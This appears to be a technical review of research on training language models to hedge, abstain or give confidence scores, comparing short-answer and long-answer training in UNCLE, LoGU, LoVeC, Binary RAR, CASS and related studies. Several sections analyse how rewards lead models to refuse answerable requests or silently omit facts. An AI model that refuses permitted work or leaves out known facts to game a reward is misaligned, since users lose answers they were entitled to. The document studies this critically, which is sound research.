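Yang and colleagues tested DPO without the SFT stage on both models and all three sets of prompts. In all six comparisons, the share of justified hedges was 4 to 10 percentage points lower than with both stages. On biographies, 62.4% of Llama's hedges were justified with DPO alone and 70.9% with both stages. Factual accuracy was higher with DPO alone in three of the six comparisons, although Yang and colleagues describe the effect of omitting SFT as a significant loss of performance. The SFT stage seems to matter mainly for the quality of the hedges.

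SFT alone isn't enough either. It raised the factual accuracy of Llama's biographies from 51.9% to 58.5%, and DPO then raised it to 71.4%. The average number of wrong claims fell from 20.4 to 11.5 after SFT and to 4.8 after DPO.

### Long answers after long training

In *UNCLE*, Yang and colleagues gave the long-trained models the same questions as the short-trained ones. The scores are percentages:

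| Long-trained model | UUR | KCR | UA | FA | EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, long answers | 40.7 | 57.6 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 51.1 |
| Mistral-7B, long answers | 37.8 | 62.2 | 59.6 | 53.3 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, short answers | 71.3 | 61.0 | 55.0 | 79.3 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-7B, short answers | 58.1 | 62.7 | 51.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |

In long answers, both models hedged on at least three times as many of their unknown facts as after short training. Llama's EA barely moved, from 50.7% to 51.1%, while Mistral's rose from 46.9% to 52.0%. The published rates imply these approximate counts:

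| Per 1,000 facts in long answers | Llama, before | Llama, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, stated correctly | 502 | 354 | 460 | 363 |
| Known, hedged | 6 | 106 | 10 | 107 |
| Known, wrong or missing | 107 | 155 | 113 | 113 |
| Unknown, hedged | 4 | 157 | 9 | 158 |
| Unknown, not hedged | 381 | 228 | 408 | 259 |

After training, the two models hedged in almost the same proportions. However, Llama got wrong or left out 48 more known facts per 1,000 than before training, while Mistral showed no increase. Without these additional errors and omissions, Llama's EA would also have risen by about five points.

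Llama's factual accuracy on *UNCLE* fell from 58.0% to 51.5%, despite the large improvement in *LoGU*'s biographies. *LoGU* doesn't penalize a model for leaving out a doubtful fact, but *UNCLE* counts a missing fact as incorrect, so Llama would score better on *LoGU* and worse on *UNCLE* if it had learned to leave out doubtful claims. Omission is only a likely explanation, though, because Mistral had the same kind of training without the same problem. Counting missing facts separately from wrong ones would show whether omission caused the drop.

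Training on long answers made the hedges more accurate. Llama hedged on 41% of its unknown facts and about 17% of its known ones, compared with 13% and 9% after training on short answers. It had partly learned to identify which facts in a paragraph it lacked, but it still gave more than half of them without a hedge.

### Short answers after long training

Training on long answers, with no short questions, also made both models much more likely to say "I don't know" in short answers. Llama did so for 71.3% of its unknown facts, up from 2.4% before training, and Mistral for 58.1%, up from 3.5%.

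They also became much more reluctant to state what they knew. KCR fell from 89.2% to 61.0% for Llama and from 89.7% to 62.7% for Mistral. The effect on the answers a user would see is clearer in counts, which here include facts that a model got right despite failing the knowledge check:

| Per 1,000 short questions | Right | Wrong | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 619 | 359 | 22 |
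| Llama, short training | 528 | 235 | 237 |
| Llama, long training | 397 | 104 | 499 |
| Mistral, untrained | 555 | 389 | 56 |
| Mistral, short training | 463 | 200 | 337 |
| Mistral, long training | 372 | 159 | 469 |

After long training, Llama gave about 130 fewer wrong answers than after short training, but also about 130 fewer right ones. If a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, the two versions are about equally good. The tradeoff was worse for Mistral, which gave about 40 fewer wrong answers and 90 fewer right ones.

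The EA results are similar. Llama scored 65.0% after long training and 63.7% after short training, a difference too small to mean much without repeat runs. Mistral did worse with long training, scoring 60.8% compared with 64.1% after short training. Both long-trained models scored clearly higher than their untrained versions.

### Does long training transfer better than short training?

Yang and colleagues conclude that training on long answers helps with short ones, "but not vice versa". They point to Llama's UUR, which reached 71.3% in short answers after long training but only 13.4% in long answers after short training. UUR rises whenever a model hedges more, however, and the long-trained models hedge far more. EA also counts the correct answers they lose. These are the changes in EA from the untrained models, in percentage points:

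| Model and training | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, short training | −0.2 | +7.9 |
| Llama, long training | +0.4 | +9.2 |
| Mistral, short training | +0.1 | +10.3 |
| Mistral, long training | +5.1 | +7.0 |

The results support the claim that training on long answers improves short ones, since it did so in both models. The evidence that training on short answers doesn't improve long ones is much weaker. Llama's long answers hardly improved by this measure even after training on long answers, so their failure to improve after training on short ones is weak evidence of poor transfer. For Mistral, the claim depends on the +0.1, which comes from the contradictory scores. The true gain could be about four points, nearly as much as after training on long answers.

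The placement of the hedges is better evidence of an asymmetry, at least in Llama. After training on short answers, Llama's hedges in paragraphs fell on unknown facts only slightly more often than on known ones. After training on long answers, the separation in short answers was much clearer: Llama hedged on 71% of the unknown facts and about 37% of the known ones.

That separation could still be partly due to more frequent hedging. If the short-trained Llama added hedges at random until it hedged as often as the long-trained one, its UUR in short answers would rise from 38.6% to about 60%, well below the 71.3% from long training. For Mistral, the same change would give about 57%, against 58.1% from long training. Long training therefore seems to have made Llama better at spotting unknown facts, while long-trained Mistral did hardly better than a short-trained model with some random hedges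 added.

The training data also differed in more than length:

- The short examples were general trivia. The long ones described people and other named subjects, which is also what *UNCLE* asks for. About a fifth of the long SFT examples were biographies, and about a third of the *UNCLE* questions concern people.
- The short examples taught a fixed refusal of the whole question. The long ones taught hedges about one detail, such as "I am not sure when she was born". That sentence also works as a complete short answer, but the refusal doesn't fit naturally inside a paragraph.
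- Although both sets had about 40,000 SFT examples, a typical long example contains four or five hedges and a short one at most one refusal. The long-trained models therefore had several times as much practice.

The labels also differed in a way that should have made the long-trained models less cautious, yet those models hedged more. If a model gets a fact right half the time, the rule for short questions, which requires ten correct answers out of ten, almost always labels it "refuse". In the *LoGU* data, the model writes the claim only once, so the claim is false, and eligible to be hedged, only about half the time.

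Topic may not be the most important of these differences. In *LoGU*, Yang and colleagues also tested the models trained on long answers on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that call for long answers and were not used in training. Llama's factual accuracy rose from 77.9% to 87.3%, so its training also helped on questions outside the training set.

Yang and colleagues suggest that deciding about many facts at once is good practice for the easier job of deciding about one. Obeso and colleagues' results fit this idea, since their detectors lost less accuracy when trained on long answers and tested on short ones than when trained on short answers and tested on long ones. A fair test would use long and short training data with the same subjects, wording and number of hedges.

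### Learning a confidence score from long answers

A model can also report its uncertainty as a number, which avoids having to word a hedge. In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer. The model can write false sentences as long as it gives them low scores. In one published example, it gives a 2 to its false sentence that doctors treat stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disorder, with antibiotics for an underlying bacterial infection.

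They used about 5,600 long answers on subjects from WildHallu. GPT-4o rated each sentence's accuracy, also from 0 to 10. For DPO, both answers in a pair contain the same sentences, but the preferred answer uses GPT-4o's ratings as its confidence scores and the rejected answer uses random wrong ones. The pair therefore trains only the model's confidence, whereas the two paragraphs in a *LoGU* pair also differ in their claims.

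Zhang and colleagues also trained a version with GRPO, using a reward based on this score for each sentence:

```
f · log(c) + (1 − f) · log(1 − c)
```

Here f is the sentence's accuracy and c is the model's confidence, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. If a sentence is entirely correct, a confidence of 0.9 scores −0.11 and one of 0.1 scores −2.30. The score is highest when c equals f, and it penalises confident mistakes especially heavily.

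They then tested the models on short TriviaQA questions with two measures. AUROC is the AUC that Obeso and colleagues used for warning signals. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. It sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

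```
ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|
```

A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose it gets 70% of its answers right and gives every answer a 7 out of 10. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 50% because the scores don't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. If it instead gives every right answer a 3 and every wrong answer a 2, its AUROC is 100%, but its ECE is high because it gives the right answers a confidence of only 30%.

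| Method on TriviaQA | AUROC (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, trained on TriviaQA | 85.9 | 2.2 |
| Checking whether repeated answers agree | 73.4 | 12.2 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 71.2 | 6.9 |
| LoVeC, GRPO | 69.2 | 6.3 |
| LoVeC, SFT only | 56.3 | 2.0 |
| Asking the untrained model for its confidence | 50.0 | 69.3 |

The SFT-only model has the lowest ECE in the table, but its scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. The DPO version improved AUROC from 50.0% to 71.2% without training on short questions. This is good evidence that confidence learned on long answers carries over to short questions to some extent.

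Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their method closely approaches Rewarding Doubt. Its AUROC improves on chance by only about three-fifths as much. But Rewarding Doubt also trained on 174,000 TriviaQA examples, about 30 times as many, and made two passes through them. The gap could come from the format, the topic or the amount of data. Training a LoVeC model on short questions would help separate these explanations, as would testing long answers from a model trained on short ones.

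Part of the gap may also arise because the model trained on long answers seems to use its confidence scores for earlier sentences as a guide when scoring later ones, and a one-sentence answer has no earlier scores. When Zhang and colleagues hid the earlier scores in a paragraph, the DPO version's rank correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 60.4% to 52.3%.

### Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts

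LoVeC's GRPO version and *LoGU* both depend on judgments of individual sentences or claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward for the whole answer, called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). A second model compares each answer with retrieved web pages, and the answer scores 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" scores 1, and so does an answer that leaves something out.

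In a long answer, this reward favours saying less. If a model is 95% sure of each of 20 independent claims, its chance of earning the reward is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With ten claims, it is 60%. A second term in the training objective keeps the model from shortening its answers by penalising it for moving away from the original model. When Chen and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model learned to give brief, uninformative answers.

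With a suitable penalty, training cut Qwen3-8B's biographies from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the reduction was therefore in false claims. Chen and colleagues report that the model also acknowledged uncertainty about particular facts, but they don't count how often, so most of the improvement could come from leaving claims out rather than expressing uncertainty.

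On short questions, they measured the share of wrong answers on PopQA, which covers both popular and obscure subjects, and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The table gives averages over the two:

| Training | Qwen3-8B, wrong (%) | Qwen3-4B, wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 68.7 |
| SFT | 60.2 | 69.2 |
| DPO | 57.2 | 68.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore reward | 42.3 | 62.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 27.6 | 41.9 |

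DPO did far worse than Binary RAR, but the two differ in both the training method and the definition of a good answer, because the DPO pairs came from VeriScore ratings. Reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward helps separate the two effects. For Qwen3-8B, switching from DPO to this method cut wrong answers by about 15 points, and then changing the reward to Binary RAR cut them by about 15 more. For the smaller model, most of the reduction came from changing the reward.

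Wrong answers fell mainly because the model abstained more, and it mostly declined questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. On PopQA, the share of questions Qwen3-8B declined rose from about 8% to 55%. Its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. If it had declined the additional questions at random, it would have lost about half of its right answers. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess, its accuracy was as high as before training, so training hadn't erased the answers.

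An abstract for the ICML 2026 version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* adds a theoretical argument that the method makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of those without. This follows from the standard solution to a reward with such a penalty:

```
new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)
```

β sets the strength of the penalty. Every answer without errors gets the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Suppose a model originally gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time, "I don't know" 5% of the time and wrong answers 75% of the time. If training reached this solution with a small β, the wrong answers would almost disappear, leaving about 80% right answers and 20% abstentions.

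That applies only to questions on which the model can learn from the rewards. On a new question, it must still estimate whether its answer is right. On PopQA, it became much more likely to abstain but not much more likely to answer correctly. The theory doesn't predict how well the ability to make that estimate carries over from one format to another.

It is also unclear how much of the short-answer result is transfer from long answers, because some of the training prompts probably called for short answers. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and people often ask chatbots brief factual questions. Chen and colleagues kept prompts whose answers contained checkable facts and for which they could retrieve at least three documents, but they don't report how many called for a short answer.

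The short tests also included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. The untrained model rarely gave that answer under the same instruction, so training made a difference. The only other condition included an instruction to guess. Neither condition shows whether the trained model would admit ignorance when asked a question without any such instruction. This matters because Wang and colleagues found that this kind of habit can disappear when the instruction is removed.

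### Leaving uncertain claims out

Omission was largely a side effect in these studies, but it was part of the aim in *Only Say What You Know* (May 2026). The paper trains reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. In the training data, each step is labeled reliable or unreliable according to the share of its claims that search results support. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything that depends on an unreliable step. Training the model on these examples by SFT is called CASS (Calibration-Aware Structured Supervision).

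The model learns to mark unreliable steps in its reasoning, such as a Best Picture award for *V for Vendetta*, and to leave them out of its answer. The answer may not tell the reader that the model was unsure about the awards. In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, the share of supported claims rose from 67.8% to 79.8%.

The study also trained models to abstain and compared them on five sets of long-answer prompts. The score combines the share of supported claims with their number, so a refusal earns nothing:

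| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| Abstention | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| Binary RAR | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| CASS | 69.1 | 71.8 |

Abstention training cut Qwen3-8B's score by more than half. If the model scored as well as before whenever it answered, it must have refused about 54% of the requests. Abstaining was bound to lower the score because saying "I don't know" earns no credit, but when the model refuses, users also lose whatever it did know.

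CASS improved scores moderately, and a further stage of training from a stronger model raised Qwen3-8B's score to 70.6. CASS helped most on biographies, where the score rose from 39.9 to 49.7.

Binary RAR's result for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' findings. On biographies, its score in the May study was 40.1, almost the same as the untrained model's 39.9. When an answer has no more than K supported claims, the F1@K formula simplifies to:

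```
F1@K = 2 × supported claims / (all claims + K)
```

Chen and colleagues measured a drop from 30.0 claims to 13.6, with the number of correct claims almost constant. If K were 20, that change would raise the score from about 35 to 51. Differences in how the studies extract and check claims are unlikely to hide an effect that large. The two training runs probably produced models that behave differently, even though both used Qwen3-8B and the same reward. Binary RAR's success at removing false claims and its effect on short answers may therefore depend on the choice of prompts or training settings.

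## Training on both formats together

Training on short questions left Llama and Mistral with few well-placed hedges in paragraphs, while training on long answers made both models decline many short questions they could have answered. To address both problems, Yang and colleagues tried training on a mix of 70% long examples and 30% short ones in *UNCLE*. They kept the same totals as before, so each mixed model received 28,000 long and 12,000 short examples in SFT, then 14,000 long and 6,000 short pairs in DPO.

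### What mixed training changed

The table gives EA, the share of all facts that each model handled properly, as a percentage:

| Training | Llama, long answers | Llama, short answers | Mistral, long answers | Mistral, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 | 53.8 |
| Short only | 50.5 | 63.7 | 47.0 | 64.1 |
| Long only | 51.1 | 65.0 | 52.0 | 60.8 |
| Mixed | 53.6 | 63.5 | 53.7 | 59.5 |

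By EA, mixed training gave both models the best long answers and the worst short answers of the three kinds of training. Llama's short-answer deficit is tiny, but Mistral's is 4.6 points compared with short training. These results contradict Yang and colleagues' statement that the mixed models perform between the other two in both formats.

The published rates imply these approximate counts for long answers:

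| Per 1,000 facts in long answers | Llama, long only | Llama, mixed | Mistral, long only | Mistral, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, stated correctly | 354 | 404 | 363 | 357 |
| Known, hedged | 106 | 103 | 107 | 149 |
| Known, wrong or missing | 155 | 108 | 113 | 77 |
| Unknown, hedged | 157 | 132 | 158 | 180 |
| Unknown, not hedged | 228 | 253 | 259 | 237 |

The two models improved for different reasons. Llama stated 50 more known facts correctly and made 25 fewer correct hedges. The number of known facts it got wrong or left out returned to its level before any training. Perhaps the short examples discouraged omission, since a short answer has nothing to leave out. Or perhaps 28,000 long examples did less damage than 40,000. Training a model on the 28,000 long examples alone would distinguish between these explanations. Mistral improved mostly by hedging more, on both unknown and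 known facts.

In short answers, mixed-trained Llama behaved almost exactly like short-trained Llama. Per 1,000 questions, it gave 529 right answers, 234 wrong ones and 237 hedges, compared with 528, 235 and 237. Long training alone had raised hedges to 499, but adding some short examples removed this effect. Llama seems more likely to have learned a separate habit for each format than a single general one. Mistral's results are harder to explain. After mixed training, it hedged on about 213 short questions per 1,000, fewer than after either short training (337) or long training (469), and it gave 282 wrong answers, compared with 200 after short training.

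If both formats matter equally, mixed training beats long-answer training by only half a point for Llama and 0.2 points for Mistral. Without repeat runs, these leads are weak evidence that mixed training is better. Mistral's comparison with short-answer training also depends on the disputed 47.0 figure. If the true figure is about 51%, short-answer training was the best choice for Mistral overall.

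### Changing the share of long answers

Yang and colleagues also varied the share of long examples from 10% to 90%, with the total amount of data fixed. Over that range, Mistral's EA on short questions fell by 7.82% (they don't say whether this means percentage points). Even in long answers, factual accuracy and EA rose at first and then declined.

They picked 70% based on these results and don't mention using a separate set of questions to choose it. If they used the test questions, the mixed models' scores are somewhat inflated.

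Raising the long share from 70% to 100% increased short-answer EA for both models, which contradicts their claim that raising it consistently hurts short answers. One possible reason is that in many of the short DPO pairs, the preferred response is an answer and the rejected one is a refusal. Even a modest number of these pairs may suppress the caution that would otherwise carry over from long training.

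Long answers also make up a larger share of the hedges than of the examples, because they typically contain four or five hedges each. At least 90% of the hedges in the SFT data are in long answers when 70% of the examples are long, and at least 30% are when only 10% of the examples are long.

### Reinforcement learning with two rewards

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* trains on both formats with a different reward for each. The short questions come from TriviaQA and from sets of maths problems, a quarter of which have no answer. Some of the long questions concern a document in the prompt. Others are TriviaQA questions that a language model rewrote to call for a longer answer, such as an introduction to a tennis player. For these, only the grader sees the source documents. The rewards are:

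```
short answer:  1 if right, 0.1 for refusing, 0 if wrong, −0.2 if unreadable
long answer:   (1 if every claim has support, otherwise 0)
               − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × density penalty
```

The density penalty discourages answers with little detail. It is 1 for an answer with no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some, and 0 for one with a lot.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The FActScore results are from 100 of that benchmark's biography prompts, and SimpleQA is a set of hard factual questions with short answers.

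| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, claims that are correct | 28.7% | 75.7% |
| FActScore, claims per answer | 16.6 | 8.0 |
| LongFact, claims that are correct | 89.9% | 97.3% |
| LongFact, claims per answer | 22.6 | 14.7 |
| TriviaQA, right / wrong | 33.7% / 65.9% | 45.4% / 28.9% |
| SimpleQA, right / wrong | 2.7% / 70.6% | 1.8% / 13.0% |

On these figures, the biographies contained about 6.1 correct claims on average, up from 4.8, while false claims fell from about 11.8 to 1.9. This improvement depended on training the model to summarise its reasoning as well, and having the grader check that summary. When the grader checked only the final answer, the trained model's biographies averaged 5.2 claims, of which 52.2% were correct. That is about 2.7 correct claims per biography, fewer than the 4.8 before training.

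### Did the caution come from the short questions?

The trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography requests. *Enhancing Reliability* attributes these refusals to caution learned on short questions, but the experiment can't show that because the models were also trained on long answers, and it didn't include a version trained only on short questions.

The long reward also strongly encourages the model to refuse. The grader is instructed to accept sentences that need no factual support, such as disclaimers, so a plain refusal should count as an answer without unsupported claims and would receive about 0.8 even with the full density penalty. A detailed biography receives 1 only if every claim is right, which was true of 5% of Qwen's biographies before training. Refusing has a higher expected reward unless the model has more than an 80% chance of getting the entire answer right, so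 the model could learn to refuse biographies without training on any short questions.

The evaluation also counts refusals as correct. After training, 44.2% of Qwen's responses to biography prompts counted as entirely correct. If about 30% of all responses were refusals, only around a fifth of the biographies it wrote were free of false claims.

The refusal rate is a little uncertain. The second model, MiMo-7B, reportedly refused about 20% of the requests, but the version with reasoning summaries scored 10.0% on the same measure. If refusals count as correct, it should have scored at least 20%. The version without summaries scored 21.2%, so the refusal rates may be for that version.

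A follow-up by the same team, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what training on long-answer prompts does alone. One version of Qwen3-4B was trained on 4,000 of these prompts, with a reward of 1 if every sentence in an answer had support and 0 otherwise. Across four long-answer tests, its factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7 per answer. Training on long-answer prompts can therefore make a model include less in its answers, even without short questions.

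On biographies written from memory, however, fewer than 1% of that model's answers passed the grader. A refusal would have passed, so the model must have refused very rarely. This fits the idea that short questions contributed to the 30% refusal rate in the earlier study. But the follow-up also penalised very short answers, which would have discouraged refusals. The cleanest test would be to repeat the earlier training with only the short questions and count refusals and hedges in biographies.

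### Why one confidence threshold can't serve both rewards

The short reward favours answering whenever the model is more than 10% sure, since a refusal earns 0.1 and a right answer earns 1. The long reward has no fixed threshold. Suppose a draft has a probability P of being entirely right, and the model could add a detail that is right with probability c. If the detail reduces the density penalty by s, and errors are independent, it should add the detail only when:

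```
P·c + s > P,   which means   c > 1 − s/P
```

If P is 80% and the detail saves 0.1, the model's confidence in that detail must be above 87.5%. If it takes three new facts instead of one to save 0.1, the model's confidence in each must be about 96%.

If a model is 50% sure who produced *V for Vendetta* and is asked only for the producer, it should answer, because answering earns 0.5 on average and refusing earns 0.1. In a paragraph that is otherwise 80% likely to be entirely right, it should leave the name out or hedge, because naming the producer lowers the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.5 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1, leaving aside the rest of the density penalty, which is the same either way).

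| Decision | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| Answer a short question | 10% |
| Add a detail that saves 0.1, if the draft is 80% likely to be entirely right | 87.5% |
| Add the same detail, if the draft is 50% likely to be entirely right | 80% |
| Add the same detail, if the draft is at most 10% likely to be entirely right | None |
| Add a detail that doesn't change the density penalty | Never worthwhile |

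Using a 10% confidence threshold everywhere would make the model fill its paragraphs with guesses, while using 87.5% everywhere would make it refuse short questions where answering earns more reward on average. Even within long answers, the threshold drops as the draft gets worse, because another error barely lowers the expected reward of an answer that almost certainly contains one already.

A model trained on both formats could learn a separate rule for each, since the prompts look different. The rule for short questions would then be of little use in long answers. Ideally, the model would estimate how likely each fact is to be right and use that estimate in both formats.

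### The intended threshold and the learned one

The short reward's 10% threshold also holds only on average. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO can move it. Suppose a model writes eight replies to a question and seven are refusals. Under the short reward above, a right answer earns 0.9 more than a refusal and a wrong one earns only 0.1 less. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes that difference in size, so the eighth reply has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. Once the model refuses a question most of the time, training therefore favours answering only if the model is more than 50% sure.

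Training can also teach a model to refuse every question, as in the abstention trap that Gao and colleagues described. When Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty for wrong answers, its median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from 100% to below 1% within ten steps. The model could still get 94–97% of them right when forced to answer. This collapse can happen only if answering everything scores worse than refusing everything. Under the short reward in *Enhancing Reliability*, that requires accuracy below 10%. Qwen3-4B got 33.7% of TriviaQA right before training, so the reward shouldn't cause a collapse there. After training, the model refused about a quarter of those questions.

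Scoring each claim in a long answer separately would make it easier to match the intended thresholds for short and long answers. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty ε for every claim in a long answer and adds 1 for every correct one. A claim therefore raises the expected reward if the model's confidence in it exceeds ε, whatever else the answer contains. Setting ε to 0.1 would give the same 10% threshold as the short reward, and a developer who wants more caution could raise both thresholds to 50%. Matching the thresholds wouldn't guarantee transfer, but the two formats would reward the same decision about the same fact.

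Rewarding the proportion of correct claims wouldn't do this. Adding a claim raises that proportion only if the model's confidence in the claim is higher than the proportion of the draft that is already correct, so the threshold changes with every draft. *Enhancing Reliability* tested this reward and found it only marginally better on claim accuracy than the all-or-nothing version.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

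Developers could also try leaving the threshold out of training and stating it in the prompt. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using short questions and 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The scoring rule in the prompt gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention, so a model should answer only when its confidence in the answer is above t.

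With the threshold t at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Making the threshold stricter, from 50% to 90%, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. The models had learned that they could abstain, but the value of t had little effect on how often they did.

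The models mostly ignored the threshold even when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule.

Training on the thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds, including 30%, did answer more questions as the threshold fell, from 5% at 75% to 27% at 50% and 64% at 30%. Both versions were fragile, though. At 75%, the version trained on two thresholds answered 1% of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90%.

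That last result suggests that caution may not transfer reliably between formats, because asking for a shorter reply was enough to remove it. Moon didn't test paragraphs or frontier models. Moon notes that four frontier models in earlier work by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, so larger models may follow such rules better.

### Choices for a developer

Making 70% of the training examples long is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence for it comes from two old models, and Mistral got much worse on short questions. The developer should tune this percentage on paired short and long questions and keep a separate set for the final test. If most users ask short questions, the best mix may contain far fewer long examples.

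The reward probably matters more than the training algorithm. Amatya and colleagues found that on-policy and offline methods performed similarly, while rewards designed for one format often failed in the other. KnowRL, one of the methods they reproduced, gives 2 points for a right short answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. After training with KnowRL, their model wrote biographies with slightly more claims, but precision fell from 35.1% to 28.1%.

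Training on long answers can also cause problems in short ones. Another method, FactGRPO, rewards supported claims in long answers. The model declined 81% of SimpleQA questions before this training and 41% after it, while its wrong answers rose from about 15% to 53% of all questions. Most of the damage may come from the SFT stage, since the reinforcement learning that followed hardly changed accuracy. Testing both formats after each stage would be sensible.

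The size of the abstention reward is another setting to tune. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards can reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. For paragraphs, rewarding each claim separately seems better than an all-or-nothing reward, which encourages the model to refuse whenever even one error is likely.

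Some penalty for brevity is necessary, but rewarding more claims is risky. In *Enhancing Reliability*, a penalty based on the number of claims produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests. Another version rewarded answers that a grader found more informative than the original model's, but it did not meaningfully increase the number of claims.

A checklist of what each answer should cover is more promising. In *From Refuse to Richness*, language models wrote such a checklist for every question. The table gives averages for Qwen3-4B over four long-answer tests:

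| Reward | Answers with full support | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and general quality | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The combined reward improved both support and coverage, though it lost much of the gain in support. It also gives no separate credit for hedges, because the grader marks each point as either covered or missing. To train a model to write "I'm not sure which awards the film won", a developer would need to add a third label for hedges. That label would have to score higher than leaving the awards out when the model doesn't know them, and lower than naming them correctly when it does.

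The system prompt should then state the behaviour the developer wants. If it offers only "I don't know", the model may refuse a whole paragraph, so it is better to ask for the facts the model is confident about and a hedge on each of the others. The same instruction should appear in training and in use, because a model can stop refusing altogether when the instruction is removed. The developer should also test the finished prompt with requests for brief answers, which are common and which undid nearly all of the abstention that Moon had trained into OLMo.
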